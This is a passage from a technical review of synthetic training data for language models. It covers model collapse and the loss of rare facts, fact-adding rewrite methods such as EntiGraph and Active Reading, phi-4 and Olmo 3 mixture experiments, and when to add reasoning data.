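Rare content would disappear even if every model were perfect. Suppose that a collection of human text states a fact k times. A perfect generator writes a new collection of the same size, in which each statement appears in proportion to its original frequency. By chance, the new collection will omit the fact altogether with a probability of about

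e^(−k)

A fact stated once in the old collection has a 37% chance of being missing from the new one, while a fact stated ten times has about a 0.005% chance. If the next model trains only on the new collection, it cannot recover the missing facts. The facts that survive may appear more or less often than before, and the process repeats. After five rounds, about 73% of the facts that started with one appearance are gone, along with 4% of those that started with ten. Practically all of the facts that started with a hundred appearances remain.

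Real models should lose rare facts faster than this. Allen-Zhu and Li's biography experiments showed that a model learns almost nothing about a person from one or two exposures, so it can't pass on most of the facts it has seen only once. Generation methods that favour likely words increase the loss. A model that doesn't know a date may also write a plausible but wrong one, which the next model can then learn.

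Common skills have much better protection, because the examples that remain still demonstrate the same rule.

### Keeping the original data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that developers don't delete their old data whenever they train a new model. The team trained a series of language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. They either replaced the previous training data with each model's output or added the output to all the earlier data. Loss on held-out stories rose with each round when they replaced the data, but stayed the same or fell when they added to it.

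The accumulated collections were also larger, which could have explained the difference. To test this, the researchers replaced the old data with generated text in growing amounts that matched the size of the accumulated collections. The models still got worse, though more slowly, so the original stories also made a difference.

Their mathematical explanation uses a series of simple linear models, in which each round of generation introduces a fresh error. If new data replace the old, every round adds its full error, and the total grows in proportion to the number of rounds. If the data accumulate, the newest batch is only 1/i of the collection at round i, and its squared error counts for 1/i². The total is then proportional to

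1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however many rounds there are.

This result counters the claim that models must become useless, but it doesn't show that rare facts survive. The experiment measured average loss, and TinyStories has little rare content to lose. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generated the stories, so even the "original" data were synthetic. A parallel experiment on images of faces gives better evidence of what can be lost. When data accumulated, the generated faces still varied in major features, but the models no longer seemed to produce details such as glasses.

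### Later evidence on collapse

*Collapse or Thrive* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) added a case closer to a developer's real situation, in which data accumulate but each model can train on only a fixed amount of them. Test loss then rose slowly instead of staying level. Keeping the original data protects less in this case because organic text makes up a shrinking share of what each model trains on.

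*When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that, under standard statistical assumptions, models can avoid collapse even as the share of real data approaches zero. It also proves that without some of those assumptions, collapse can happen arbitrarily fast even while the original data remain in the training set. Keeping the original data is therefore good practice, but it doesn't guarantee that models will avoid collapse.

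Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight different meanings of "model collapse" in 28 papers, which explains some of the disagreement. Researchers have looked at the same graph and disagreed about whether it showed collapse, because some count any rise in loss and others only a rise without limit. The paper forecasts no catastrophic rise in average loss under realistic conditions. It does expect models to lose rare real data, and says that nobody knows how much or how quickly. This concession carries some weight because two of its four authors also worked on the 2024 reply. (Both also worked on *Collapse or Thrive*, so the three papers are not independent of one another.)

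The same paper estimates that total collapse, in which a model can produce only one output, could take trillions of generations with realistic amounts of data. But rare facts can disappear much sooner. In the calculation above, more than a third of the rarest facts were gone after the first round.

Whether a single round does harm seems to depend on how the text is generated. Kang and colleagues saw no sign of decline with rephrased text and got their worst results with textbook-style text. Each rephrased document is based directly on a source text, whereas text generated without a source contains only what the generator retained from its training.

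*Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* (Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence that a model can lose recall without losing skill. The researchers fine-tuned small models on text that the models had written without any prompt. A Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters improved at reasoning, mathematics and code, although some of the gains faded with further training. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters didn't improve at mathematics or code. In experiments with Pythia models, benchmark scores held steady or rose while the models' ability to reproduce passages word for word fell by more than 95%. This shows that ordinary benchmarks can miss a large loss of specific stored text, though a model that can't recite a passage may still know the facts in it and be able to state them in other words.

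Rare skills may be at risk too. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) warns that repeatedly fine-tuning a model on its own output can gradually reduce its coverage of unusual abilities. An uncommon programming language, like an obscure fact, appears in few examples, so losing even some of them could weaken the model's skill.

Researchers have started to measure rare content separately. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) aims to forecast, from one round of generation, the chance that a model's coverage of rare content will fall below a chosen fraction of its original level. *SynthSentry* (2026), a paper on detecting synthetic text in training data, cites earlier evidence that language models can remain fluent as their facts deteriorate. A developer who checks only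 average loss or prose quality could miss such damage.

Rephrasing avoids a chain of copies only if developers rephrase the original pages instead of earlier rewrites. This is harder when models wrote some of the web pages. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that leading laboratories already hold large collections of human-written text, so they don't need to recover it from today's web. But those collections can't contain facts about later events, so developers still need new pages from people who know what happened.

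## Making synthetic text that adds facts

A new page usually states each of its facts once, and a model learns almost nothing from a single exposure. Training on the page many times helps a little, but training on varied text generated from it helps far more. In one experiment, this quadrupled the number of questions a model answered correctly. Synthetic text therefore doesn't harm a model's knowledge merely by being synthetic. But in every experiment described here that used real documents, the generator had a document containing the facts in its prompt, so it didn't have to recall them.

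### Memorised facts that a question cannot reach

Allen-Zhu and Li showed the problem with repetition in an earlier experiment with invented biographies. They trained a model on one biography for each of 100,000 people, always with the same six sentences in the same order, from birth date to city of work. After 540 passes, the model could complete the biographies almost perfectly. They then fine-tuned it on questions such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" for half of the people and tested it on the other half. Varying the biographies greatly changed the test results.

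| Biographies of each person in the training data | Correct answers about the other half |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| Five, with different wording but the same order | 41% |
| Five, with the same sentences in different orders | 70% |
| Five, with different wording and different orders | 96.6% |

A model five times larger, trained for 1,350 passes on one biography per person, also failed. To find out why, the researchers trained a simple classifier to predict a person's employer from the model's internal state at different points in the biography. When the model had trained on one biography per person, the classifier was right only about 2% of the time until the word just before the employer's name, where it was almost always right. When the model had trained on five varied biographies per person, the classifier was nearly always right as soon as the model had processed the person's name.

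The first model had apparently stored something like "the person born on 2 October 1996 who studied communications at MIT works at Meta". A question gives only the name, so the model can't retrieve the employer. The birth date always came straight after the name, and it was the one detail the model could often give (33% of the time). These facts were in the parameters but hard to retrieve, and fine-tuning did not fix that.

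Adding questions about half of the people to the main training data, which had one biography per person, enabled the model to answer 86.6% of questions about the other half. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports that models trained on restatements, questions and implications of a fact could apply it and combine it with other facts more accurately than models trained repeatedly on the same statement.

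### Synthetic continued pretraining

In *Synthetic Continued Pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2025) wanted to teach a model the contents of a small collection of texts, where each fact may appear only once. They used 265 articles and short books, totaling 1.3 million tokens. Their method, EntiGraph, first has a model list the important people, things and ideas in each text. The model then gets the text again with two or three items from the list and describes how they are related. Finally, the researchers continue pretraining the target model on these descriptions, mixed with some general web text so that it keeps its other abilities.

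For the invented passage about the Harwick footbridge, the list might include Ellen Tarrant and the railway company. A description of the two could say that the railway company paid £1,950 towards the footbridge that Tarrant designed, even though the passage never mentions them in the same sentence. Each new pair leads to a different way of presenting the facts, which gives more variety than asking for another paraphrase.

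GPT-4 generated 455 million tokens in this way, about 350 for each token of the original text. The researchers trained Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters on this synthetic text and tested it on 4,609 multiple-choice questions with four options each. They also tested retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search system finds relevant passages and adds them to the model's prompt.

| Llama 3 8B | No lookup | With lookup |
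|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 39.5% | 60.4% |
| After training on the original texts | 38.2% | not reported |
| After training on EntiGraph text | 56.2% | 62.6% |

Training on the original texts made the model slightly worse, while EntiGraph gave it four fifths of the improvement that lookup did. Simple paraphrases improved accuracy much more slowly than EntiGraph. The researchers stopped generating paraphrases at 38 million tokens, when the gap was already clear, so they didn't test whether ten times as many would have narrowed it.

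The gain is unlikely to have come from GPT-4's own knowledge. Without the texts, GPT-4 scored only 51.3%, less than the small model trained on its descriptions. When a Llama model with 8 billion parameters generated the descriptions instead, accuracy was lower, but adding more text raised it at the same rate.

Yang and colleagues also built a mathematical model of why rearranging a text can help when it adds no information. Suppose that the originals directly state a share p of all possible links between pairs of entities. Each generated description picks a pair at random. If a chain of stated links connects them, the description spells out the chain and the direct link between its ends. After t descriptions, the share of links that the trained model has stored is about

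p + C(1 − Σ μ(k)(1 − a_k)^t)

Here C depends on how many pairs are connected by at least one chain, a_k is the rate at which descriptions supply one group of links, and μ(k) is that group's share of the total. As t grows, the sum shrinks to zero and the result levels off at p + C. More text therefore stops helping once it has stated everything that follows from the source. In the experiment, accuracy was still rising at 455 million tokens.

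### Which kinds of variety help

In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) let the model choose how to vary the text. It proposes ways to study a particular document, such as putting events on a timeline or linking a fact to related ones, then carries out each one. They compared this with simpler methods on 3,449 SimpleQA questions whose answers are in Wikipedia, using about 4 billion generated words for each method.

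| Training text, all from the relevant Wikipedia articles | Correct answers, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|
| None | 7.4% |
| The articles, repeated | 15.9% |
| Paraphrases | 25.7% |
| Questions and answers | 47.9% |
| Active Reading | 63.3% |

With the right article in its prompt, the original model scored 65.9%, only slightly more than the model that answered from memory. Telling the generator to prepare for a trivia contest raised the Active Reading score to 66.3%.

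Paraphrases keep the structure of the original, which may be why adding more of them eventually stops helping. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, tested this with 36 scientific papers, court opinions and medical case reports that were too recent to be in the model's training data. They compared paraphrases with the same number of tokens of versions written as textbook chapters, blog posts and forum answers. Under conditions close to real pretraining, a 7-billion-parameter model's score on factual questions rose from 34.3% to 37.2% with repeated originals, 37.5% with paraphrases added and 42.3% with only the new formats. On questions that required combining facts, the model scored 50.9% with the new formats and about 42% with the other two. A 1-billion-parameter model gained little from the new formats, so the method may not suit very small models.

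Lee and colleagues also suggest that batch size explains why earlier studies disagreed about paraphrasing. When each training update used a small batch of text, repeating the original text soon made the model overfit, and paraphrases prevented this. Larger batches contained more general text, which also prevented overfitting, so paraphrases helped little.

The original texts are still worth keeping, because in the same experiments, models trained only on the new formats gave lower probabilities to the exact phrases in the source. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report from the Russian company Yandex, gives further evidence from a quiz based on Wikipedia. Training on repeated encyclopedia pages led to a score of 59.5%. Training only on questions and answers made from those pages raised the score by 0.1 points, and training only on rewrites raised it by 2.3, but combining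 both with the repeated pages raised it by 6.9.

### Combining documents with questions

In *Synthetic Mixed Training*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) used the same collection of articles and short books as EntiGraph. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on up to 700 million tokens from four existing methods, including EntiGraph and Active Reading. With each method, accuracy levelled off below the score for lookup. When they instead trained on equal amounts of generated questions and Active Reading documents, accuracy kept rising and reached 67.0%, compared with 65.3% for lookup.

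To find out what each part contributed, the researchers replaced the questions about the stories with questions about unrelated medical documents. The model still learned more about the stories from this mixture than from the story documents alone. Questions evidently teach a model how to recall what it has stored, a skill that carries over to other subjects. Questions about the stories worked even better, so they also helped the model learn the facts. The documents supply fuller accounts of the material. Mixing several kinds of document without questions brought almost no benefit.

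Han and colleagues included short explanations in the answers to their generated questions, and accuracy was poor without them. These explanations may be why they found questions more effective than Active Reading when an 8-billion-parameter model generated both. Lin and colleagues had found the reverse. A 70-billion-parameter generator improved the Active Reading documents but not the questions.

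A further change, called Focal Rewriting, gives the generator a specific question to focus on in each document. This makes the documents cover more of the source, and it raised accuracy on the stories to 68.2%. The table compares this final version with lookup on three collections.

| Collection and model | Lookup only | Training only | Training and lookup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories and articles, Llama | 65.3% | 68.2% | 69.7% |
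| Stories and articles, Qwen | 69.2% | 70.1% | 73.6% |
| Medical documents, Llama | 70.0% | 71.2% | 80.3% |
| Medical documents, Qwen | 73.7% | 76.7% | 82.3% |
| Company finances, Llama | 48.0% | 52.6% | 54.3% |
| Company finances, Qwen | 58.8% | 55.5% | 60.2% |

Training beat lookup in five of the six cases, but mostly by small margins, and the finance test has only 150 questions. The comparison also depends on how well an 8-billion-parameter model uses the passages it receives. In the earlier EntiGraph experiments, GPT-4 answered 86% of the questions about the stories with the right article in its prompt. Lookup also needs no retraining when a document changes. Training and lookup together beat either one alone in every case, which is the more useful result.

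Larger models need less generated text. The researchers estimate that a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model would match lookup on the stories after training on about 100 generated tokens per original token, while a 1.7-billion-parameter model would need about 800. Both estimates extrapolate well beyond the amounts tested.

### Larger collections

Facts are harder to learn when they come from a larger collection. When Lin and colleagues added 4 or 16 times as many other Wikipedia articles to the training set, the model recalled substantially fewer of the original facts. They recovered the loss by making larger updates to the parameters and mixing in much more ordinary pretraining text. They then generated a trillion tokens from 6 million Wikipedia articles. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on this text outscored the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on factual questions.

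Yandex's developers had a similar problem with longer training. In short runs, their rewrites raised scores on a hard factual test by about 6 points, but the expected gains did not appear in much longer runs with many more documents. The developers think this happened because each useful fact made up a smaller share of the data, and they found that extra passes through the data didn't help. This resembles the threshold that Gu and colleagues found with invented biographies. Generating rewrites for about 30% of a broader set of factual web pages restored a gain of about 3 points in a short run. A longer run that combined this with other data improvements gained about 5 points.

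### Training only on SYNTH

Most of these experiments added facts to models that had already trained on ordinary text or were also training on it. SYNTH, the collection described in *It's All Training*, replaces ordinary text altogether. It contains almost 80 billion tokens generated from source passages of about 80 million, or roughly a thousand tokens for each source token. For most of the factual questions and answers, the generator's prompt included the source passage and a related one. One question in five calls for a refusal, a correction or a cautious answer.

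The team trained three identical 600-million-parameter models on about 158 billion tokens each. The first was trained on SYNTH, the second on English Wikipedia, repeated about 17 times, and the third on educational PDF documents filtered from the web. The team also briefly fine-tuned the last two because they couldn't otherwise produce valid multiple-choice answers.

| Training text | 22 multiple-choice tests | 8 open-ended tests | GPU-hours, including generation |
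|---|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | 26.1% | 10.2% | 945 |
| Filtered PDF documents | 25.1% | 13.5% | 1,019 |
| SYNTH | 42.2% | 24.3% | 2,379 |

The open-ended tests are a better measure of knowledge, since five of the eight test recall and both other models were close to guessing on the multiple-choice tests. The SYNTH model answered 24% of TriviaQA, 10% of PopQA and 2% of SimpleQA correctly. The models used equal compute only if the compute for writing SYNTH is left out. The last column includes a quarter of that compute, because the team trained four models on the data. A developer who generated the text for one model would need about 7,000 GPU-hours.

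A second test measured how accurately the models described 500 subjects chosen from the source articles. A judge model split each response into separate claims and checked them against the article. Of the claims that the article confirmed or contradicted, the 600-million-parameter SYNTH model got 79% right, compared with 66% for Qwen3-0.6B, which is about the same size but was trained on about 36 trillion tokens. The choice of subjects favours SYNTH, because its models had trained on many questions about these same articles.

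The team therefore also tested 600 subjects from outside the source articles. On these, a 13-billion-parameter SYNTH model declined to answer 67% of the time, up from 20%, and the accuracy of the claims in its answers fell from 82% to 62%. OLMoE, a web-trained model that uses about as many parameters for each token, declined only 7% of the time and was still 81% accurate. Training only on SYNTH mainly teaches a model the facts in the source passages. New sources can add to those facts. After training on text generated from telecommunications articles and standards, the 600-million-parameter model's score on a telecommunications test rose from 42% to 57%.

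### Checking the sources and the rewrites

Developers should first check whether the sources contain the facts that users will ask about. Yandex's developers used a search engine to find pages that helped answer their test questions, then looked for those pages in their training data. They found only 35% of them. They had collected another 24% but later filtered them out, and had never collected the remaining 41%. They did not use these results to build the final training data, because that would have tailored it to the test.

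Rewrites can also leave facts out. *MeMo* (2026) reports that, in a system that turns documents into questions and answers, generating more of them did not reliably capture facts that the first attempt had missed. Having the generator review its own questions and fill the gaps didn't help much either. The number of generated tokens is therefore a poor measure of coverage. A developer can instead list the facts in a sample of documents and check that each appears in the rewrites, along with the name of its subject. A bridge's cost, for example, is useless if the text doesn't identify the bridge. Han and colleagues found that accuracy fell when the generated text left out details such as the story's title or the company's name.

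Having the source in the prompt makes false statements less likely but doesn't rule them out. For example, a generator asked to relate Ellen Tarrant to the railway company might write that she worked for it. Yang and colleagues checked 150 sentences of EntiGraph text by hand. About half were matters of opinion, and almost all the others were accurate. They warn that errors could be more common with harder material, such as research papers. For legal texts, Yandex's developers checked citations, removed incorrect references and excluded laws no longer in force, because even a faithful rewrite of such a law would be out of date.

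Developers should look for phrases and formats that recur across the generated text. Yandex's generated answers about people's ages always included the birth date and, for people who had died, the year of death. A model trained on these answers could say how old the writer Lermontov was when he died. But when the prompt included an example stating the year of Pushkin's birth, the model answered the same question with "1814", the year Lermontov was born. Asking each test question with several different examples in the prompt can expose such faults. After Yandex reworded the generated answers and placed them in more varied contexts, the fault no longer appeared in the cases it tested.

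## Setting the share of synthetic data

A developer with good synthetic text still has to decide what share of the training tokens should be synthetic. Microsoft's work on phi-4, from December 2024, is the clearest published case of the trade-off. Newer models have since overtaken phi-4, but its developers tried several mixtures, tested both recall and skill, and published the losses as well as the gains.

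### A model trained without web pages

Phi-3, the previous model, trained first on mostly filtered web pages and then on mostly synthetic text. As the synthetic collection grew, Abdin and colleagues noticed that organic text was adding less. They compared pairs of models that trained on the same number of tokens after an identical first phase. One model in each pair saw a fixed set of synthetic text 4 times and the other saw it 12 times, and fresh web pages made up the remaining tokens. The models that saw the synthetic text 12 times scored higher on MMLU, although they had seen fewer web pages.

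The developers then trained a 13-billion-parameter test model on synthetic text alone, repeating each source more than 20 times. For another version, half the training tokens came from web pages that a model had rewritten. The table shows how many points higher or lower each scored than phi-3-medium, which was trained on both web pages and synthetic text.

| Test | Synthetic text only | Half synthetic text, half rewritten web pages |
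|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | +12.1 | +13.3 |
| MBPP | +5.0 | +7.6 |
| MATH | +4.9 | +8.1 |
| GSM8K | +2.2 | +1.8 |
| MMLU | +0.8 | +0.3 |
| TriviaQA | −14.8 | −7.7 |

The model trained only on synthetic text still beat phi-3-medium by an average of 1.8 points across all eight of the developers' tests, and its MMLU score rose slightly. If they had not run TriviaQA, the developers might have concluded that they no longer needed web pages.

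The gains came partly from better synthetic data, because the collection included sources that phi-3 had not trained on. These sources could have improved mathematics and coding even if synthetic data had made up a smaller share of the mix. The rewritten pages halved the drop in TriviaQA score and improved most of the skill scores, so a large synthetic share does less harm to recall when much of the synthetic text is rewritten from real documents.

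How the developers selected questions for the synthetic data may have contributed to the loss. They had a model answer each question several times and discarded the question as too difficult or ambiguous if the answers completely disagreed. But a model that doesn't know an obscure birthday also gives a different date each time, so this filter would tend to remove questions about rare facts. Nobody has tested how much this mattered.

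### Mixture tests with a trillion tokens

To find a better mixture, Abdin and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on 1 trillion tokens each, a tenth of the number used for phi-4. Code and specially acquired sources, such as academic papers and books, always made up a quarter of the tokens. They varied the split of the other three quarters among synthetic text, filtered web pages and rewritten web pages. The scores below are differences, in points, from those of the mixture they eventually chose.

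| Sources sharing 75% of the tokens | MATH | GSM8K | HumanEval | MMLU | TriviaQA | Average of eight tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic text | +4.0 | +2.1 | −6.1 | +3.3 | −3.0 | +0.8 |
| Synthetic text and rewritten pages | +1.2 | +1.5 | −1.2 | +0.6 | −3.7 | +0.4 |
| Synthetic text and web pages | −0.7 | −0.7 | −4.3 | −0.6 | +6.9 | 0.0 |
| All three equally | −5.4 | −5.8 | −1.2 | −3.3 | +3.3 | −2.2 |

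The mixtures without web pages raised MATH scores and lowered TriviaQA scores, and adding web pages did the opposite. HumanEval is an exception to the idea that synthetic text improves skill, because the most synthetic mixture scored 6.1 points below the chosen one, though that is only 10 problems out of 164. All four trial mixtures scored below the chosen one on HumanEval, so an unusually good result for the chosen mixture could explain much of the pattern. On MBPP, the other coding test, the most synthetic mixture scored 0.4 points above the chosen one. These results don't show whether more synthetic text helps or harms coding.

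When combined with synthetic text, original web pages gave a score 10.6 points higher than rewritten ones on TriviaQA, which tests recall, while the rewrites gave a MATH score 1.9 points higher. The developers had turned many passages into exercises, discussions and reasoning tasks, which can omit names and dates, as the mathematics problem about the Harwick footbridge did. The rewrites also contained only 290 billion unique tokens, compared with 1.3 trillion for the web pages, so they probably covered fewer facts.

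In these tests, unlike in the 13-billion-parameter experiment, replacing some of the synthetic text with rewritten pages did not improve recall. This may be because the smaller models always trained on some books and papers, so they had other sources for many of the facts in the rewrites.

### Phi-4's final mixture

The final mixture gave 40% of the tokens to synthetic text, not counting rewritten pages.

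| Source | Share of training tokens | Unique tokens | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 15% | 1.3 trillion | 1.2 |
| Rewritten web pages | 15% | 290 billion | 5.2 |
| Other synthetic text | 40% | 290 billion | 13.8 |
| Code, both organic and synthetic | 20% | 820 billion | 2.4 |
| Acquired sources | 10% | 580 billion | 1.7 |

The number of passes follows from the share. Phi-4 trained on about 10 trillion tokens, so for synthetic text

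passes = (0.40 × 10 trillion) / 290 billion ≈ 13.8

This text made up only 9% of the unique tokens, but repetition raised it to 40% of the training tokens. Including the rewritten pages, 55% of the training tokens were synthetic, plus an unstated part of the code. "40% synthetic data" can therefore describe very different mixtures, depending on whether the figure counts unique tokens or training tokens.

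Two of the trial mixtures had higher averages than this one, but both had lower TriviaQA scores. Abdin and colleagues chose to include more knowledge-rich web pages and acquired sources to balance the model's abilities. Their mixture scored 3 points higher on TriviaQA than the most synthetic mixture, but an average of 1.3 points lower on the other seven tests. The mixture of synthetic text and web pages scored another 6.9 points higher on TriviaQA and an average of 1 point lower on the other tests. The developers could measure these trade-offs, but they still had to decide how much recall mattered. For a model that will have to answer factual questions without a search engine, the mixture with more web pages looks like the better choice.

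The developers also noted that the gap between their mixture and the more synthetic ones largely closed after post-training. If they meant the gap in mathematics and reasoning, this supports their choice, since later training could recover the lost skill. Supervised fine-tuning used about 8 billion tokens, which can provide a lot of practice at solving problems but few new facts. The developers gave no figures and did not say whether the difference in recall closed too. Training phi-4 to decline questions also makes its later recall scores, such as its low SimpleQA score, hard to interpret.

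Before post-training, phi-4 scored less than a point below phi-3 on TriviaQA. A model can therefore train mostly on synthetic text and recall nearly as much as its predecessor on this test, if the rest of the mixture supplies enough facts.

### Why the synthetic models recalled less

The TriviaQA losses have at least three possible causes, and the phi-4 experiments can't fully separate them. The synthetic text may not have contained the facts. It also displaced web pages, and it may have done some further harm of its own, but the developers ran none of the controls that would show whether it did.

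The models may also have learned a different style of answering. Much of phi-4's synthetic text works through problems step by step, while TriviaQA answers are short. The example answer in the prompt should have reduced this mismatch, but the developers did not report pass@k, which could have helped rule out this explanation.

The model trained on original web pages scored 10.6 points higher on recall than the one trained on rewritten pages, even though both also trained on the same kind of synthetic text and had plenty of practice with its style. This suggests that style was not the main cause. Heavy repetition is another possible cause for the 13-billion-parameter model, which trained on every source more than 20 times.

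### Mixture tests since phi-4

Ettinger and colleagues, the developers of Olmo 3, ran a similar comparison in 2025. They trained the same model on three 100-billion-token mixtures during mid-training, varying the subject of the data more than its origin.

| Mid-training mixture | Open-ended questions | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages, questions and instructions | 72.5 | 27.5 | 11.9 |
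| Web pages, mathematics, code and reasoning | 65.9 | 60.8 | 35.6 |
| Final mixture, with all of these | 73.1 | 57.3 | 31.2 |

About 58% of the final mixture was synthetic, including most of the questions and answers. The mixture achieved about 90% of the possible gain in mathematics without lowering the score on open-ended questions. Those questions include reading comprehension, so the score doesn't measure only recall. Still, the result suggests that most of the damage comes from leaving out one kind of data entirely, and that a balanced mixture can avoid that damage.

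Smaller tests showed that the effect of a source depends on what accompanies it, so a short test of one source can show a loss that doesn't occur in the full mixture. In a 5-billion-token run, adding synthetic reasoning data raised HumanEval from 7.9 to 19.5 but lowered MMLU from 55.2 to 53.7 and open-ended questions from 53.7 to 52.9. In a full 100-billion-token mixture, including reasoning and instruction data raised scores in every group, and open-ended questions rose from 66.7 to 68.1.

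The type of synthetic text mattered too. Ettinger and colleagues tried five subsets of Nemotron-CC, a public NVIDIA collection, and kept only the one with varied questions and answers. The other four, including one made by extracting knowledge from web pages, gave worse results than natural text.

The share of synthetic text may matter little over a short training stage if that text restates the documents it replaces. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) compares real web pages, questions and answers made from those pages, and a mixture of the two. Each run continued training an 8-billion-parameter model for 10 billion tokens and included the same mathematics data. The averages over six tests were 44.0%, 44.1% and 43.9%, respectively. The developers chose the real pages because they scored higher on MMLU and GSM8K, but the leads of 0.6 and 1.5 points are too small to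 mean much. None of the six tests measured recall on its own.

In longer runs, the best share seems to depend on model size. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that at the trillion-token scale, a 3-billion-parameter model did best with about 12.5% synthetic text and a 6-billion-parameter model with about 25%. The larger model was tested only with none, 125 billion and 250 billion synthetic tokens, and it did best with the most, so its optimum could be higher. The best share also depended on the measure used. In one set of runs, loss kept falling as synthetic text increased, while most question-answering scores peaked and then declined.

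Production models now use far more synthetic text than phi-4 did. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes generating more than 8 trillion tokens, about 6.5 trillion of them by rephrasing web pages. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) states that about 80% of the mid-training data for Solar Open, a Korean and English model, was synthetic. The model's developers also kept 170 billion tokens of high-quality pretraining text in this stage to prevent forgetting.

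### Adding reasoning data early or late

A developer with a collection of worked solutions can use it during pretraining or save it for fine-tuning. The NVIDIA paper *Front-Loading Reasoning* (Akter, Prabhumoye et al., 2025) compared these options by training four 8-billion-parameter models on 1 trillion tokens each. One used only general data, including web pages, mathematics and code. For the other three, a fifth of the tokens were reasoning data in question-and-answer form.

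The experiment used two collections of reasoning data. The large one had 336 billion tokens on varied subjects, with answers of uneven quality that averaged about 550 tokens. The small one had 1.2 million carefully selected examples, mostly mathematics, with solutions averaging more than 10,000 tokens. One model trained on each collection, one on both, and one on neither. All four then received the same fine-tuning on the small collection.

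| Reasoning data in pretraining | Mathematics | Code | MMLU | Average after pretraining | Average after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.2 | 40.9 | 61.7 | 52.7 | 29.9 |
| Small collection | 52.6 | 44.3 | 61.5 | 55.0 | 37.3 |
| Large collection | 75.6 | 49.9 | 65.9 | 64.1 | 46.7 |
| Both | 72.4 | 52.6 | 65.4 | 64.1 | 51.0 |

(The last two columns use different tests, and those after fine-tuning are harder.)

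Large and varied data worked much better than small and narrow data in pretraining. Repetition may explain part of the difference. The small collection contains roughly 12 billion tokens, at a little over 10,000 per example, so the model trained on it must have gone through it about 17 times to reach 200 billion tokens, while the model trained on the large collection did not finish one pass.

In fine-tuning, the small collection worked better. Models that had seen reasoning data in pretraining averaged 45.0 after fine-tuning on the small collection and 31.5 after fine-tuning on the large one. When Akter and colleagues kept only the 2% of the large collection with answers longer than 4,096 tokens, one model's average rose from 32.8 to 42.7. Long answers therefore seem to account for much of the small collection's advantage at this stage.

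Akter and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can't make up for a lack of reasoning data in pretraining. Doubling the fine-tuning data for the model pretrained without reasoning data raised its average only from 29.9 to 34.0, still below the other three models. After reinforcement learning, it averaged 37.9, compared with 56.7 for the model pretrained on both collections.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of timing, because the models that were trained on reasoning data early were also trained on more of it. Doubling the fine-tuning data gave the model that started late about 100 billion tokens of reasoning, by a rough estimate from the number and length of the examples. The other models had 200 billion in pretraining and about 50 billion more in fine-tuning.

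Some of the gap after fine-tuning also seems to come from models failing to give a usable answer. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions with four options each, random guessing would score 25%. The model without early reasoning data scored 15.9%, and the one pretrained on the small collection scored 8.5%. Lack of knowledge alone is unlikely to explain scores this far below chance. Early reasoning data may have helped the models finish long solutions and state an answer, as well as reason better.

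The NVIDIA experiments did not test factual recall without documents. MMLU, the closest substitute, showed no sign of harm after pretraining, but its scores can rise while recall falls. A test with the SYNTH collection is more useful for judging recall, though it used a much smaller model, with 600 million parameters. The developers retrained the model without SYNTH's written reasoning, keeping the questions, answers and total number of tokens the same. *It's All Training* reports that factual recall fell by an average of 0.5 points, while the score on a test of domain reasoning about nuclear topics fell by 10. Written reasoning therefore took up part of the token budget without reducing recall, at least when the accompanying answers also stated the facts.

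### Timing with the amount held constant

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining*, trained models with 150 million parameters on mathematical web pages and worked solutions. Solutions made up 20% of the total tokens in every run, and only the point at which they were introduced varied. The loss on GSM8K solutions was 1.744 when the worked solutions were present from the beginning, 1.771 when they started 40% of the way through, and 2.411 when they filled the last fifth of the run.

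Delay never helped, but a moderate delay did little harm. The run with the very late start was also the only one to end with no web pages, so this lack of variety may explain some of its poor result. Another set of runs varied the share of solutions instead. The best share was 20%, with a loss of 1.608, compared with 1.785 for web pages alone and 7.513 for solutions alone. The solutions-only run repeated the same 277 million tokens about 36 times. The only measure was loss on arithmetic word problems, so the runs did not test recall.

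Early mixing can help with specialised subjects too. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), from DatologyAI, tested this on 1-billion-parameter models trained on 200 billion tokens, using 300 million tokens each of chemistry text, music notation and mathematical proofs. Some models received the specialised data only in fine-tuning, while others also received it in pretraining, at a share of up to 5%. Early mixing lowered the final loss on the specialised text by 0.8% to 2.0%, and models without it needed 1.4 to 1.75 times as many pretraining tokens to reach the same loss. Both groups could repeat the data in fine-tuning for as long as it helped, so extra passes at that stage don't explain the advantage. When the specialised collection was very small, however, adding it later in pretraining worked better.

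### Balancing facts with examples that use them

Reasoning examples teach a model how to combine facts, but they may cover only some of the facts it needs. Huang and colleagues studied this problem in an artificial world where each fact links one item to another, and a reasoning example follows a chain of L links. Every fact appeared on its own in training, but a fraction q never appeared in a reasoning example. The researchers tested whether a model could use those facts in a chain.

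For a simplified model, they proved that the best weight to give the separate facts in training is approximately

β = 1 / (2 − z + √(z² − z + 1)), where z = L(1 − q)

With two-step chains and half of the facts withheld, z is 1 and the facts should get half the weight. With eight-step chains, z is 4 and their weight rises to 62%, so reasoning examples get a smaller share when the reasoning is longer. The researchers suggest that each long example already provides a lot of practice at combining facts and uses more of the budget, which makes broad coverage of the facts more valuable.

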